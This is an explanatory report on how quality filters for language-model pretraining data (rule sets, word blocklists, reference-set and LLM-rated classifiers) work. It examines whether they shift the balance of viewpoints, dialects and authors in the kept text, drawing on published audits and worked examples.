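# Does filtering training data for quality narrow the range of views a model holds?

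## How are training documents judged, and what is a range of views?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, by practising on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Most of the text comes from the public web. A few companies run their own web crawlers, and many other developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. Developers discard most of this material before training begins. Quality filters are the rules and programs that select which documents to keep, based on how good the text is judged to be. Determining whether they also narrow the range of views in the text requires knowing how the filters work and what a range of views is.

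### Why developers discard most of the web

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, a 2019 paper from Google, found that most of the raw web text extracted from Common Crawl was menus, error messages, gibberish and repeated passages rather than natural language. Training on such text can make a model worse, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), possibly because people rarely use models to produce it.

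The other reason for filtering is that every token takes computing time, which limits how many a developer can train on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, while the web pages it had sorted for cleaning, excluding those in other languages, came to 111 trillion. But if filtering leaves too little text, the model has to train on the same pages repeatedly.

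Developers usually remove duplicate pages in a separate step. That step removed about half of Beam's text, but it removes text for being copied, not for being low quality.

### Hand-written rules and word lists

The simplest filters check surface features of a page. The Google team used such filters to build C4, a cleaned web crawl. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop or question mark. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose.

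Such rules are blunt, and Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule alone removes around 30% of tokens. When they built FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, they looked for rules that removed less. They measured more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, and derived 16 candidate rules from the values at which the worse version had more pages. They then trained small models on text filtered by each rule and compared their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. They kept three rules, which remove a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines make up 10% or more of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. They depend only on layout, so a forum thread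 of short replies can fail the last rule just as a page of menu links does.

A word blocklist, by contrast, rejects a page for a single word. C4 excludes every page containing any entry on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the list, and found that it reduced the number of pages by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The discarded pages were therefore about three times as long, on average, as those kept, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. They also found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, and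 they advised against using a blocklist.

Some developers chose to keep using rules. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens, combined rules used for C4 and for an earlier DeepMind model, citing published arguments against letting a model judge quality.

### Classifiers that compare a page with a reference set

A classifier is a small model that learns from examples to sort things into groups. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

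1. The developer picks a reference set, a modest collection of texts to treat as good, and draws an equal number of pages at random from the crawl.
2. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its wording.
3. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. It gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, which measures how readily it takes that page for a member of the reference set.
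5. The developer keeps the top-scoring fraction.

"Quality" here means resembling the chosen examples in the ways that set them apart from the rest of the web. The choice of examples therefore strongly affects which documents are rated high quality.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's reference texts for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, which consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. For each page with score s, a program drew a random number from a heavy-tailed distribution and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s, so there was no flat cut-off. With OpenAI's setting, the chance of keeping a page works out to (2 − s) to the power −9. That is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, under 3% for 0.5, and 1 in 512 for 0, so a few pages unlike the reference texts were kept. *The Pile* (2021), which describes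 an open dataset, reports that a replica of the filter kept about 6% of pages at this setting. OpenAI also added the reference texts directly to the training mix, and GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered crawl.

Other developers used different examples. For the first LLaMA model, Meta used a classifier to find pages like those that Wikipedia articles cite, according to the survey of filters in *AboutMe* (2024).

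The most influential recent method comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). The team trained a very simple classifier, which looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, to distinguish about 200,000 reference examples from as many random web pages. Half of the reference set comes from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers. The other half is high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and readers vote on the replies. After applying hand-written rules and removing duplicates, the team kept the 10% of remaining pages that the classifier scored highest.

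Li and colleagues chose this reference set by training models with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on differently filtered text, with everything else held fixed. They averaged each model's results on 22 language tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfection. Filtering with the new reference set gave 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mix resembling GPT-3's and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. Looser cut-offs did worse, with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. They also reported that human judgements of quality were of little help in choosing data. The comparison rated text by its effect on test scores and did not consider the range of opinion in it.

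*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier using DCLM's method, and the classifier placed a short news item at the very bottom of its ranking. The item reported that the fashion label Pyer Moss had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies, and its only fault was that it did not resemble an answer to a question.

### Classifiers that copy a large model's score

A newer kind of classifier learns from a large language model's ratings instead of a reference set. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. A page earns one point for giving some basic information on an educational topic and a second for touching on matters relevant to education, even in a disorganised way. It earns a third for being coherent and suitable for a school curriculum, a fourth for resembling a textbook chapter, and a fifth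 for being outstanding teaching material. The instructions focused on primary and middle school because the model otherwise favoured technical pages such as research abstracts.

Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to imitate the ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 reduces the text kept from 5.4 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). A model trained on the stricter selection scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

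None of the five points is for factual accuracy, so a clear, well-organized lesson that contains a false statement can still get all five, unless the rating model happens to mark it down for the error.

The two popular classifiers also differ in which pages they rate as good. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran both on one crawl snapshot and compared the 1,000 websites that each favoured most; only 368 appeared on both lists. Reflection tested them on a small set of hand-labelled pages, chosen to be difficult, by measuring how often each ranked a good page above a bad one. DCLM's classifier did so 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

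### What developers use now

Current pipelines apply these methods in sequence. For Beam's English pages, Reflection removed duplicates, then applied rules that removed 68% of the remaining tokens, then used a classifier that removed 55% of what was left. The classifier was trained on several hundred thousand pages that a large model had labelled as worth keeping or not.

| Collection | Text at the start | Text kept | Share kept overall | Share kept by the classifier | Source |
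|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 156 billion | 11% | none used | Dodge and colleagues |
| GPT-3's web text | 45 terabytes | 570 gigabytes | about 1% | about 6% (replica) | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*; *The Pile* |
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% | 10% | Li and colleagues |
| FineWeb-Edu | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion | 4% | 9% | Penedo and colleagues |
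| Beam, English web | 101 trillion tokens | 6.7 trillion | 7% | 45% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The overall shares can't be used to compare how strict the filtering was, because DCLM's pool included every language, FineWeb's 36 trillion tokens had already passed a first round of rules, and most of the totals include the removal of duplicates.

The 2024 recipes are still used directly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully documented training run, which used DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu as published without scoring the pages again. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering with a 0-to-5 educational score of the same type, with a cutoff that became stricter as training went on. One late phase kept the top half of pages, and the next kept the top 35%.

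Others have moved from discarding pages to weighting them. *Olmo 3* (2025) repeated higher-scoring text more often during training and got better results than with a flat cut-off. Reflection did the same with the English text it kept, repeating the best of it about twice. In its experiments, the best share of text to keep also grew with the size of the training run, so larger runs may favour a looser filter. *K2-V2* (2025) repeated pages according to how many copies appeared in the crawl, which treats popularity as a rough sign of merit.

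Blocked web addresses and trained safety classifiers have largely replaced word lists. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes both replacements, along with a model that scores each page on several qualities. One is factual accuracy, which is the closest any of these pipelines comes to checking whether a page is true.

Everything above concerns developers who publish their methods. Many others treat data selection as a trade secret, so the filters behind the most widely used commercial models are mostly unknown. Li and colleagues note that even companies that release their models often describe the training data only in outline.

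### Writers, subjects and positions

People who build datasets often call them diverse, which can mean that the documents vary in who wrote them, what they are about, or what stance they take. A text's stance is the position it takes for or against a claim or policy.

The subjects, authors and positions in a set of documents can vary separately. A hundred articles on rent control by writers in forty countries could all oppose it, while a dozen essays from one seminar could take four different positions. Subjects are the easiest to measure. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, found that their educational filter raised the share of pages on history, culture and politics and lowered the share on business and entertainment. The filtered pages could still express fewer political positions, even with a larger share about politics.

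From here on, viewpoint diversity means how many distinct positions on a question are present and how evenly they are represented. The effective number of views combines both in a single number, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares, where pᵢ is the share of position i. It is 3 for three equally common positions and about 2.5 for shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a filter shifted those shares to 80%, 18% and 2%, the number would fall to about 1.8, although all three positions would still be present.

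A drop in that number is not always a loss, because some positions are wrong. The claim that vaccines cause autism, for example, is false, and the evidence has settled the matter. A dissenting view is one that a minority of informed people hold, and it may turn out to be true or false. A few astronomers, for example, think that galaxies rotate as they do because the accepted law of gravity needs changing, rather than because of unseen dark matter. A filter could in principle remove false claims and keep dissenting views, but it would need a way to tell them apart, and resemblance to Wikipedia or to a school lesson is at best an indirect one. Even a rating for factual accuracy may not separate them if the rating model gives lower scores to whatever departs from the majority opinion it has learned.

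### What it means for a model to hold a view

A language model has no convictions in the ordinary sense, so "a range of views" needs a testable definition. This report uses three.

A model can describe a view, such as modified gravity, if it accurately explains who holds it, what they believe and what they cite in support. It can argue a view if, when asked, it makes a case that the view's supporters would recognise as their own. It states a view by default if it gives that view in answer to an open question that doesn't hint at which answer the user wants. The best way to measure the default is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. These counts also give an effective number of views for the model.

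A model could narrow in one sense and not in the others. If it always names dark matter as the explanation, but can set out the alternative fully and argue for it well, it has narrowed only in its defaults. Many users would be content with that. If it cannot explain the alternative at all, rewording the question will not help. A modest number of good documents is probably enough for a model to learn to describe a position, while its defaults probably depend more on how common each position is in the training text, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

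The choice of model to test also matters. A base model is a pretrained model that has had no further training. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences and rewards, and can change what the model says by default. A narrow range of answers from a finished assistant is therefore weak evidence about the filter's effect. The cleanest comparison is between two base models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, that differ only in the filter. Li et al. and Penedo et al. ran such comparisons, but to measure benchmark scores.

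A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be true. If only 60% are, it is overconfident. Calibration is simple to check on trivia but much harder to check on contested questions, where informed people disagree and the evidence does not yet settle the matter. A researcher can use questions that were open when the training data was collected and have since been settled, or can compare the model's confidence with the share of experts who hold each view. The second method tests agreement with the experts, who may be wrong.

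With these terms, the worry about quality filters becomes three claims about what happens when a developer filters more strictly and changes nothing else:

1. The model states fewer falsehoods.
2. The effective number of views in its answers to contested questions falls, and it may also become worse at describing or arguing the less common ones.
3. Its calibration on contested questions gets worse, in the direction of overconfidence.

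Any of these could hold without the others.

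## How can a filter that does not look at opinions remove them?

The filters described so far select pages by layout, by single words, or by how closely a page resembles a reference set or a school lesson, and none of them uses the page's stance. They can still change the balance of opinion in the text, because people with different views often write differently, at different lengths and in different places.

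### How pass rates change the shares

The pass rate of a group of documents is the share of them that a filter keeps. If view i has share pᵢ before filtering and pass rate aᵢ, its share afterwards is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ × aᵢ / ā

where ā is the average pass rate over all pages on the question, Σ pⱼaⱼ. A view gains share if its pass rate is above the average and loses share if it is below. If every view has the same pass rate, the shares stay as they were, even if the filter discards 99% of the pages.

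Suppose pages on some question take three positions, A, B and C, and a developer could apply either of two filters, X or Y.

| | Share before | Pass rate, filter X | Share after X | Pass rate, filter Y | Share after Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 70% | 12% | 79.6% | 8% | 60.9% |
| View B | 25% | 8% | 19.0% | 12% | 32.6% |
| View C | 5% | 3% | 1.4% | 12% | 6.5% |
| Effective number of views | 2.11 | | 1.75 | | 2.33 |

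Filter X passes 10.55% of the text overall but 12% of the text expressing view A, so view A's share rises from 70% to 70 × 12 / 10.55 = 79.6% of the filtered text. View C loses almost three quarters of its share, and the effective number of views falls from 2.11 to 1.75.

Filter Y discards slightly more text than filter X and raises the number to 2.33. A real filter might do this if supporters of the majority view mostly repeated it in short posts, while dissenters argued at length. So filtering can widen or narrow the range of views, depending on which views' pages pass more often.

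### Why two views might have different pass rates

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. For 10,000 opinion pieces, they estimated how much each of several traits changed the score with the others held constant. On a scale of 0 to 100, a piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" took off 5. Together, these traits explained about a third of the variation in scores.

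Moderate differences in score can produce large differences in pass rate. These estimates put an impersonal, 1,600-word article about 23 points above a first-person, 400-word article on the same topic. If the long one scores 0.73 and the short one 0.50, OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 keeps the long one 12% of the time and the short one less than 3% of the time. That is roughly the gap between views A and C under filter X, and neither article's opinion affects it. If doctors defend a medical guideline mostly in long review articles, while patients who dispute it mostly write short accounts of their own treatment, the filter would remove a far larger share of the objections than of the defences.

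Who published a page can also affect whether the filter keeps it. Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages in GPT-3's reference set and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The most common sources included large British and American news outlets. Pages expressing a view that such outlets rarely carry therefore have few pages in the reference set to resemble. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) makes the broader point that a reference set is unlikely to contain examples of everything people would consider high quality.

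Presentation also affects scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average scores from all three classifiers tested, although the rewriting model was told to keep the information the same. *Gaperon* (2025) suggests that a classifier may also favour a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning. That format probably suits settled questions better than contested ones.

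A trait that helps a page pass one filter can hurt its chances with another. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and format, then selected the best-scoring 29 billion tokens twice, once with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and once with DCLM's.

| Kind of page | Share before filtering | Share after FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Share after DCLM's classifier |
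|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Neutral reference articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

The multiplier in the formula above, aᵢ/ā, is a share after filtering divided by the share before. For comment sections, it is about 0.5 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 1.5 with DCLM's. Both selections kept 14.5% of the tokens, so the pass rates for comment sections were about 8% and 22%, respectively. The rates probably differ because half of DCLM's reference set is Reddit posts. The share of a view that people express mainly in comment threads could therefore fall by half with one popular filter and grow by half with the other.

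A filter that selected pages only by topic and format would not change the balance of views among, say, political blogs. To see how much of each filter's benefit came from topic and format, Wettig and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on text that matched the filtered text's mix of topics and formats but was otherwise chosen at random. This produced 84% of the gain in average test scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. Much of the benefit of DCLM's classifier therefore apparently comes from choosing between pages with the same topic and format. Such a filter could pass one view more often than another even if supporters of both wrote about the same subject in the same sort of publication.

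### What a classifier's score measures

Developers often describe a reference-set classifier as a way to find more text like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues, whose account of the procedure appeared in the previous section, show that it does something different. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the reference set and p_web(x) the probability of drawing it from the raw web. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of pages from each, gives the score

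s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

This score increases with the ratio r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x), so a page scores high if it is much more likely in the reference set than on the web. Suppose one type of page makes up 10 in every million documents in both collections. Its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.5. Another type makes up 1 in every million reference documents but only 1 in every 20 million web pages. Its ratio is 20 and its score is 0.95, although it is one-tenth as common in the reference set as the first type.

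So a rare view is not at a disadvantage just for being rare. Suppose 5% of web pages on a question take view C, and the classifier can pick up the wording that goes with it. That wording will raise a page's score if C's share of the reference pages on that question is above 5%, and lower it if C's share is below 5%. But pages that express a view in ordinary web language will tend to score low for that language, even if some reference documents express the view in the same way.

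Nait Saada and colleagues tested how far filtered text resembles the reference set. They filtered a web crawl using five reference sets, varied the fraction of pages they kept, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally improved. They also measured each model's error in predicting the text of the reference set. A lower error suggests that the training data was more like the reference set. If filtering worked by selecting text that resembles the reference set, this error should have kept falling as the filter became stricter.

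Instead it fell and then rose again for every reference set except the one made from the science test itself. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

The ratio explains the curve. A filter keeps pages for which r(x) is above some threshold τ. If it keeps a fraction k of the web, the text that remains has the distribution

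p_kept(x) = p_web(x) / k = p_ref(x) / (k × r(x)) when r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

So the filter also removes pages that resemble some of the reference documents, namely those that look like ordinary web text and score below τ. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing a reference set of a million documents into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, models predicted the highest-scoring group better, while their errors on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. The average over all ten groups gave the U-shaped curve. Adding dissenting essays to a reference set therefore does not guarantee that similar pages will survive the filter, particularly if the essays read like ordinary blog posts.

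This hidden filtering of the reference set can raise test scores. In another experiment, the researchers used the top-scoring 20% of the crawl as a new, very large reference set. They then filtered the crawl again, keeping the 1% of pages that scored highest against the new set. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set. Developers who judge filters by benchmark scores therefore have a reason to use text that is less like the web as a whole and covers less of the reference set.

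They also asked whether the score measures quality in a more general sense. They defined dataset A as cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text better than a model trained on B does. This test mostly ranked datasets with different proportions of scrambled documents in the expected order, but it did not reproduce a quality classifier's ranking. Models trained on pages from the middle of the classifier's ranking predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30%, and the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%. The team thought this might be because the middle pages are more diverse.

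They concluded that the score reflects similarity of style or subject more than quality. One of their classifiers had learned to give short documents high scores because its reference documents were shorter than the web pages it saw in training. GPT-3's filter, by contrast, gave higher scores to longer opinion pieces. Length is not a sign of merit, but a filter that favors a certain length can change the balance of views if one side writes longer pages. These experiments used small models and did not label any opinions, so they explain how a filter could shift views but do not measure whether it does.

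### Strict cut-offs and several filters in a row

A stricter cut-off usually makes pass rates more unequal. Suppose that scores for pages supporting A and C follow bell curves of the same width, with C's centred half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that keeps 50% of A's pages keeps 31% of C's, so A's pass rate is 1.6 times C's. A cut-off that keeps 10% of A's pages keeps 3.7% of C's, which raises the ratio to 2.7. If only 1% of A's pages pass, the ratio is more than four. A small average difference in style therefore matters much more when a developer keeps 1% of the web than when it keeps half.

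Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, observed a similar pattern for kinds of text. Gao applied a GPT-3-style filter at six levels of strictness, with Reddit-linked pages as the reference set, and estimated how much of the remaining text resembled books. That share stayed about level until the filter was discarding some 60% of documents, and then fell sharply, whereas a filter that favoured good writing in general should have raised it. Text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. Average scores on 13 language tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

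Most developers also apply several filters, and the pass rates multiply. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.6 trillion tokens, cut them to 200 billion by applying rules and removing duplicates, and then selected 29 billion, less than 2% of the original. Suppose that each of three filters keeps 50% of A's pages and 40% of C's. Each filter alone looks only mildly uneven. After all three, 12.5% of A's pages and 6.4% of C's remain, so C is about half as large relative to A as it was before filtering.

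This calculation only works if each pass rate is measured on the pages that survived the earlier filters. If all three filters penalise informal wording, the first may remove most of C's informal pages, and C's remaining pages may then pass the later filters at the same rate as A's. The losses build up more when the filters penalise different things, such as short lines, a blocklisted word and a personal tone. An audit of one filter alone can therefore overstate or understate its effect in a full pipeline.

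### When a view becomes too rare to learn

Shares do not show how many documents are left. If there are 2,000 pages on the question in the earlier example, 100 of them express view C before filtering, and Filter X leaves 3. It leaves 168 pages for A and 40 for B.

Research on factual knowledge suggests that document counts this small matter. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many relevant documents it saw in pretraining, and reported evidence that the link is causal. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu and found that it was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in at least 51 documents as when it appeared in one to five.

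Forgetting may partly explain how such a filter removes opinions. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and events into the training of a seven-billion-parameter model. Each encounter made the correct answer more probable, but the gain faded as the model trained on other text. They hypothesise that if the gap between encounters is too long, the model loses each gain before the next encounter and never learns the fact, however long training lasts.

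Limited capacity may be another reason. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 1.28 million invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them when they made up 30% of the mix, but its accuracy was 80% when they made up 40%. The researchers argue that a model of limited size predicts best by using its capacity where it most reduces error, which leaves out facts that are rarely repeated. In their experiments, a model ten times larger could learn facts that appeared about one fourteenth as often.

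In both accounts, the effect depends on how often something comes up during training, not on the number of pages. A developer with a fixed training budget replaces discarded pages with others that passed the filter, or repeats pages that passed. A view then comes up less often only if its pages pass the filter at a lower rate than the corpus as a whole. DCLM's classifier, for instance, multiplied the share of text about politics by 1.6. If the question in the example were political and its share grew by the same factor, filter X would make view B come up about 20% more often in training, even though B's share of the pages on the question fell from 25% to 19%. The model might become better at describing B and less likely to state it by default. View C would come up less than half as often as before.

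Filtering can help a model learn the text that remains. When Gu and colleagues discarded 44% of their biographies at random and kept the total amount of biographical text the same, accuracy over the full set rose from near zero to 40%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. But repeating a few pages is probably a poor substitute for many pages by different writers. Chang and colleagues found that models generally forgot exact repeats faster than paraphrases.

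All of this evidence concerns facts, whereas a view usually combines several claims and arguments. Some of these also appear in pages that oppose the view, so a model might learn to describe it from its critics. But common views might also make it harder for a model to recall rarer views on the same question. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts.

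The problem also seems to change as models grow. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth, and found that frontier models store the rare ones almost as often but have more trouble recalling them. Quality filters tend to keep text like Wikipedia pages, even little-read ones, so the result may not extend to views that appear only in blogs and forums. For rare views with a few well-written sources, the finding suggests that a large model could describe the view when a user names it but would seldom bring it up unprompted.

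## Whose writing and which opinions do quality filters remove?

Several teams have run real filters on pages whose origins they knew and compared the results for different groups. Most audits sort pages by who wrote them, because a school's postcode or a website's "about" page is easier to classify than the opinions in a text. The few that examine opinions use broad categories such as left and right.

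### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

Gururangan and colleagues used high-school newspapers because a school's location shows what sort of community its writers come from. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American schools published from 2010 to 2019, scored them with their replica of GPT-3's filter, and linked the schools to census data. For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score varied with the school's surroundings.

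Schools scored higher if they were large or in urban, educated or wealthy areas, though each effect was modest. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was about one point higher if the urban share of the county's population was 14 percentage points higher, or if the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. It was also about one point higher if local home values were twice as high or the school was four times as large.

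Together, these effects can be substantial. The estimated average score is about 36 for a school with 2,000 students in a fully urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have a degree. It is about 22 for a school with 250 students in a fully rural county where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have a degree. OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 keeps an article scoring 36 about twice as often as one scoring 22. But all these factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, so the scores of urban and rural school newspapers overlapped a great deal.

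The study's closest measure of opinion was the county's vote in the 2016 presidential election, which it included in an extra analysis. In that analysis, the average score fell by 1.1 points for every ten-point rise in the Republican share, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. Rural areas vote Republican so consistently that the analysis cannot separate the two effects. The researchers thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to explain how students write. Still, the filter gave lower average scores to writing from Republican areas, which could shift the balance of opinion in the filtered data if students tend to share their neighbours' views. The Reddit-linked pages in the reference set may also lean liberal, since 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal in 2016 and 19% conservative.

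The researchers also found that the scores mostly did not agree with other judgements of merit. About 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable scored no differently from 7,700 articles from unreliable ones. An article alleging that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 93. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the score depended far more on the exam question than on the essay's grade. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 74, while no other question averaged more than 22. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction, and also lower than amateur fan fiction.

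A fringe claim can therefore pass this filter easily if it is written like a news story. The filter is most likely to remove views expressed in personal, local or informal writing, whether or not they are true.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

*AboutMe* describes a much broader audit, covering 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creator. The team used software to identify each site's subject from this page, whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation, and, where possible, the creator's occupation and country. They then took another page at random from each site and ran six quality filters on it, along with four filters that check whether a page is in English. For filters that produce a score, the team looked at which groups' pages were kept most often when the filter kept only the top 10% of pages, and which were removed most often when it removed only the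 bottom 10%.

A website's subject had the most effect on whether filters kept its pages. When a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept only the 10% of pages it scored highest, it kept 32% of pages from news and media sites and 43% of pages by people who called themselves game developers. When it removed only the 10% it scored lowest, it removed 31% of pages by home inspectors. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored other subjects highly, keeping 26% of pages from research and university sites and 25% from film sites. The subjects that scored well look much like the interests of Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors.

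Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford professional editors. A set of hand-written rules from DeepMind, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Business pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and the gap remained for most filters when the team compared sites on the same subject. This is evidence against the idea that filters simply favour institutions over ordinary people. But someone with a personal website and an "about" page is not typical of people who write online, and the audit did not cover people who only post comments.

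The quality classifiers scored pages by people in less prestigious occupations slightly lower, and national income had no significant relationship with a country's scores.

Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. DeepMind's rules removed 31% of pages from East Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, and one of the language checkers was 2.4 times as likely to remove an East Asian page. This was partly because many East Asian sites belonged to manufacturers and sellers of equipment, whose pages scored low in every region. But after the team controlled for subject and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent with all four language checkers. Some of the affected pages mixed English with another language, and others contained many foreign names. Developers treat language checking as separate from quality filtering, so an audit of quality classifiers alone would miss a considerable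 part of this loss.

### Word lists and other harm filters

The blocklist used for C4 removed documents in some varieties of English much more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate which variety each document was in. The list removed 42% of documents classified as African American English, 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6% of those classified as White-aligned English.

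Even so, the list explains only part of why African American English is so rare in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished collection, and the list's pass rates imply that it made up about 0.11% before the list was applied. Most of the scarcity must come from the crawl itself, C4's other filters, or the model's poor detection of the dialect in long documents.

Dodge and colleagues also grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by subject. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and the rest included documents on science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity, and some of the removed documents were legislative discussions of same-sex marriage. The list therefore removed text on a politically contested question, but supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage both use words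 such as "sex", and nobody counted how many documents from each side the list removed.

A blocklist is meant to remove offensive or dangerous text, so it is better described as a harm filter than as a quality filter. The two types can have opposite effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran both on the same samples of about 100,000 web documents and counted how many mentions of known people each filter removed. In their results, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries.

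| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference set | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women more often, mainly because it contains sexual terms, while the quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often. The quality classifiers were also more likely to keep sentences that a harm filter had flagged than sentences overall. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept about 90% of the flagged sentences, compared with 85% of all sentences, and the Reddit-based one kept 69%, compared with 55%.

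Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested whether people agree with four harm filters, two of them word lists and two trained classifiers. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove from a training set. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

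The students marked 54 sentences as worth keeping because they expressed a political viewpoint, and 17 as worth removing because they were politically slanted. One sentence they wanted to keep accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. The study's three guardrails, which are models that check what a finished assistant reads or writes, all flagged it, but none of the four harm filters did. An assistant may therefore avoid repeating such a view for reasons unrelated to what developers removed before pretraining.

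These results provide little evidence about quality filters, which often reject pages that contain nothing offensive. In particular, the 88.5% figure does not mean that people would have kept most of the pages a quality filter discards.

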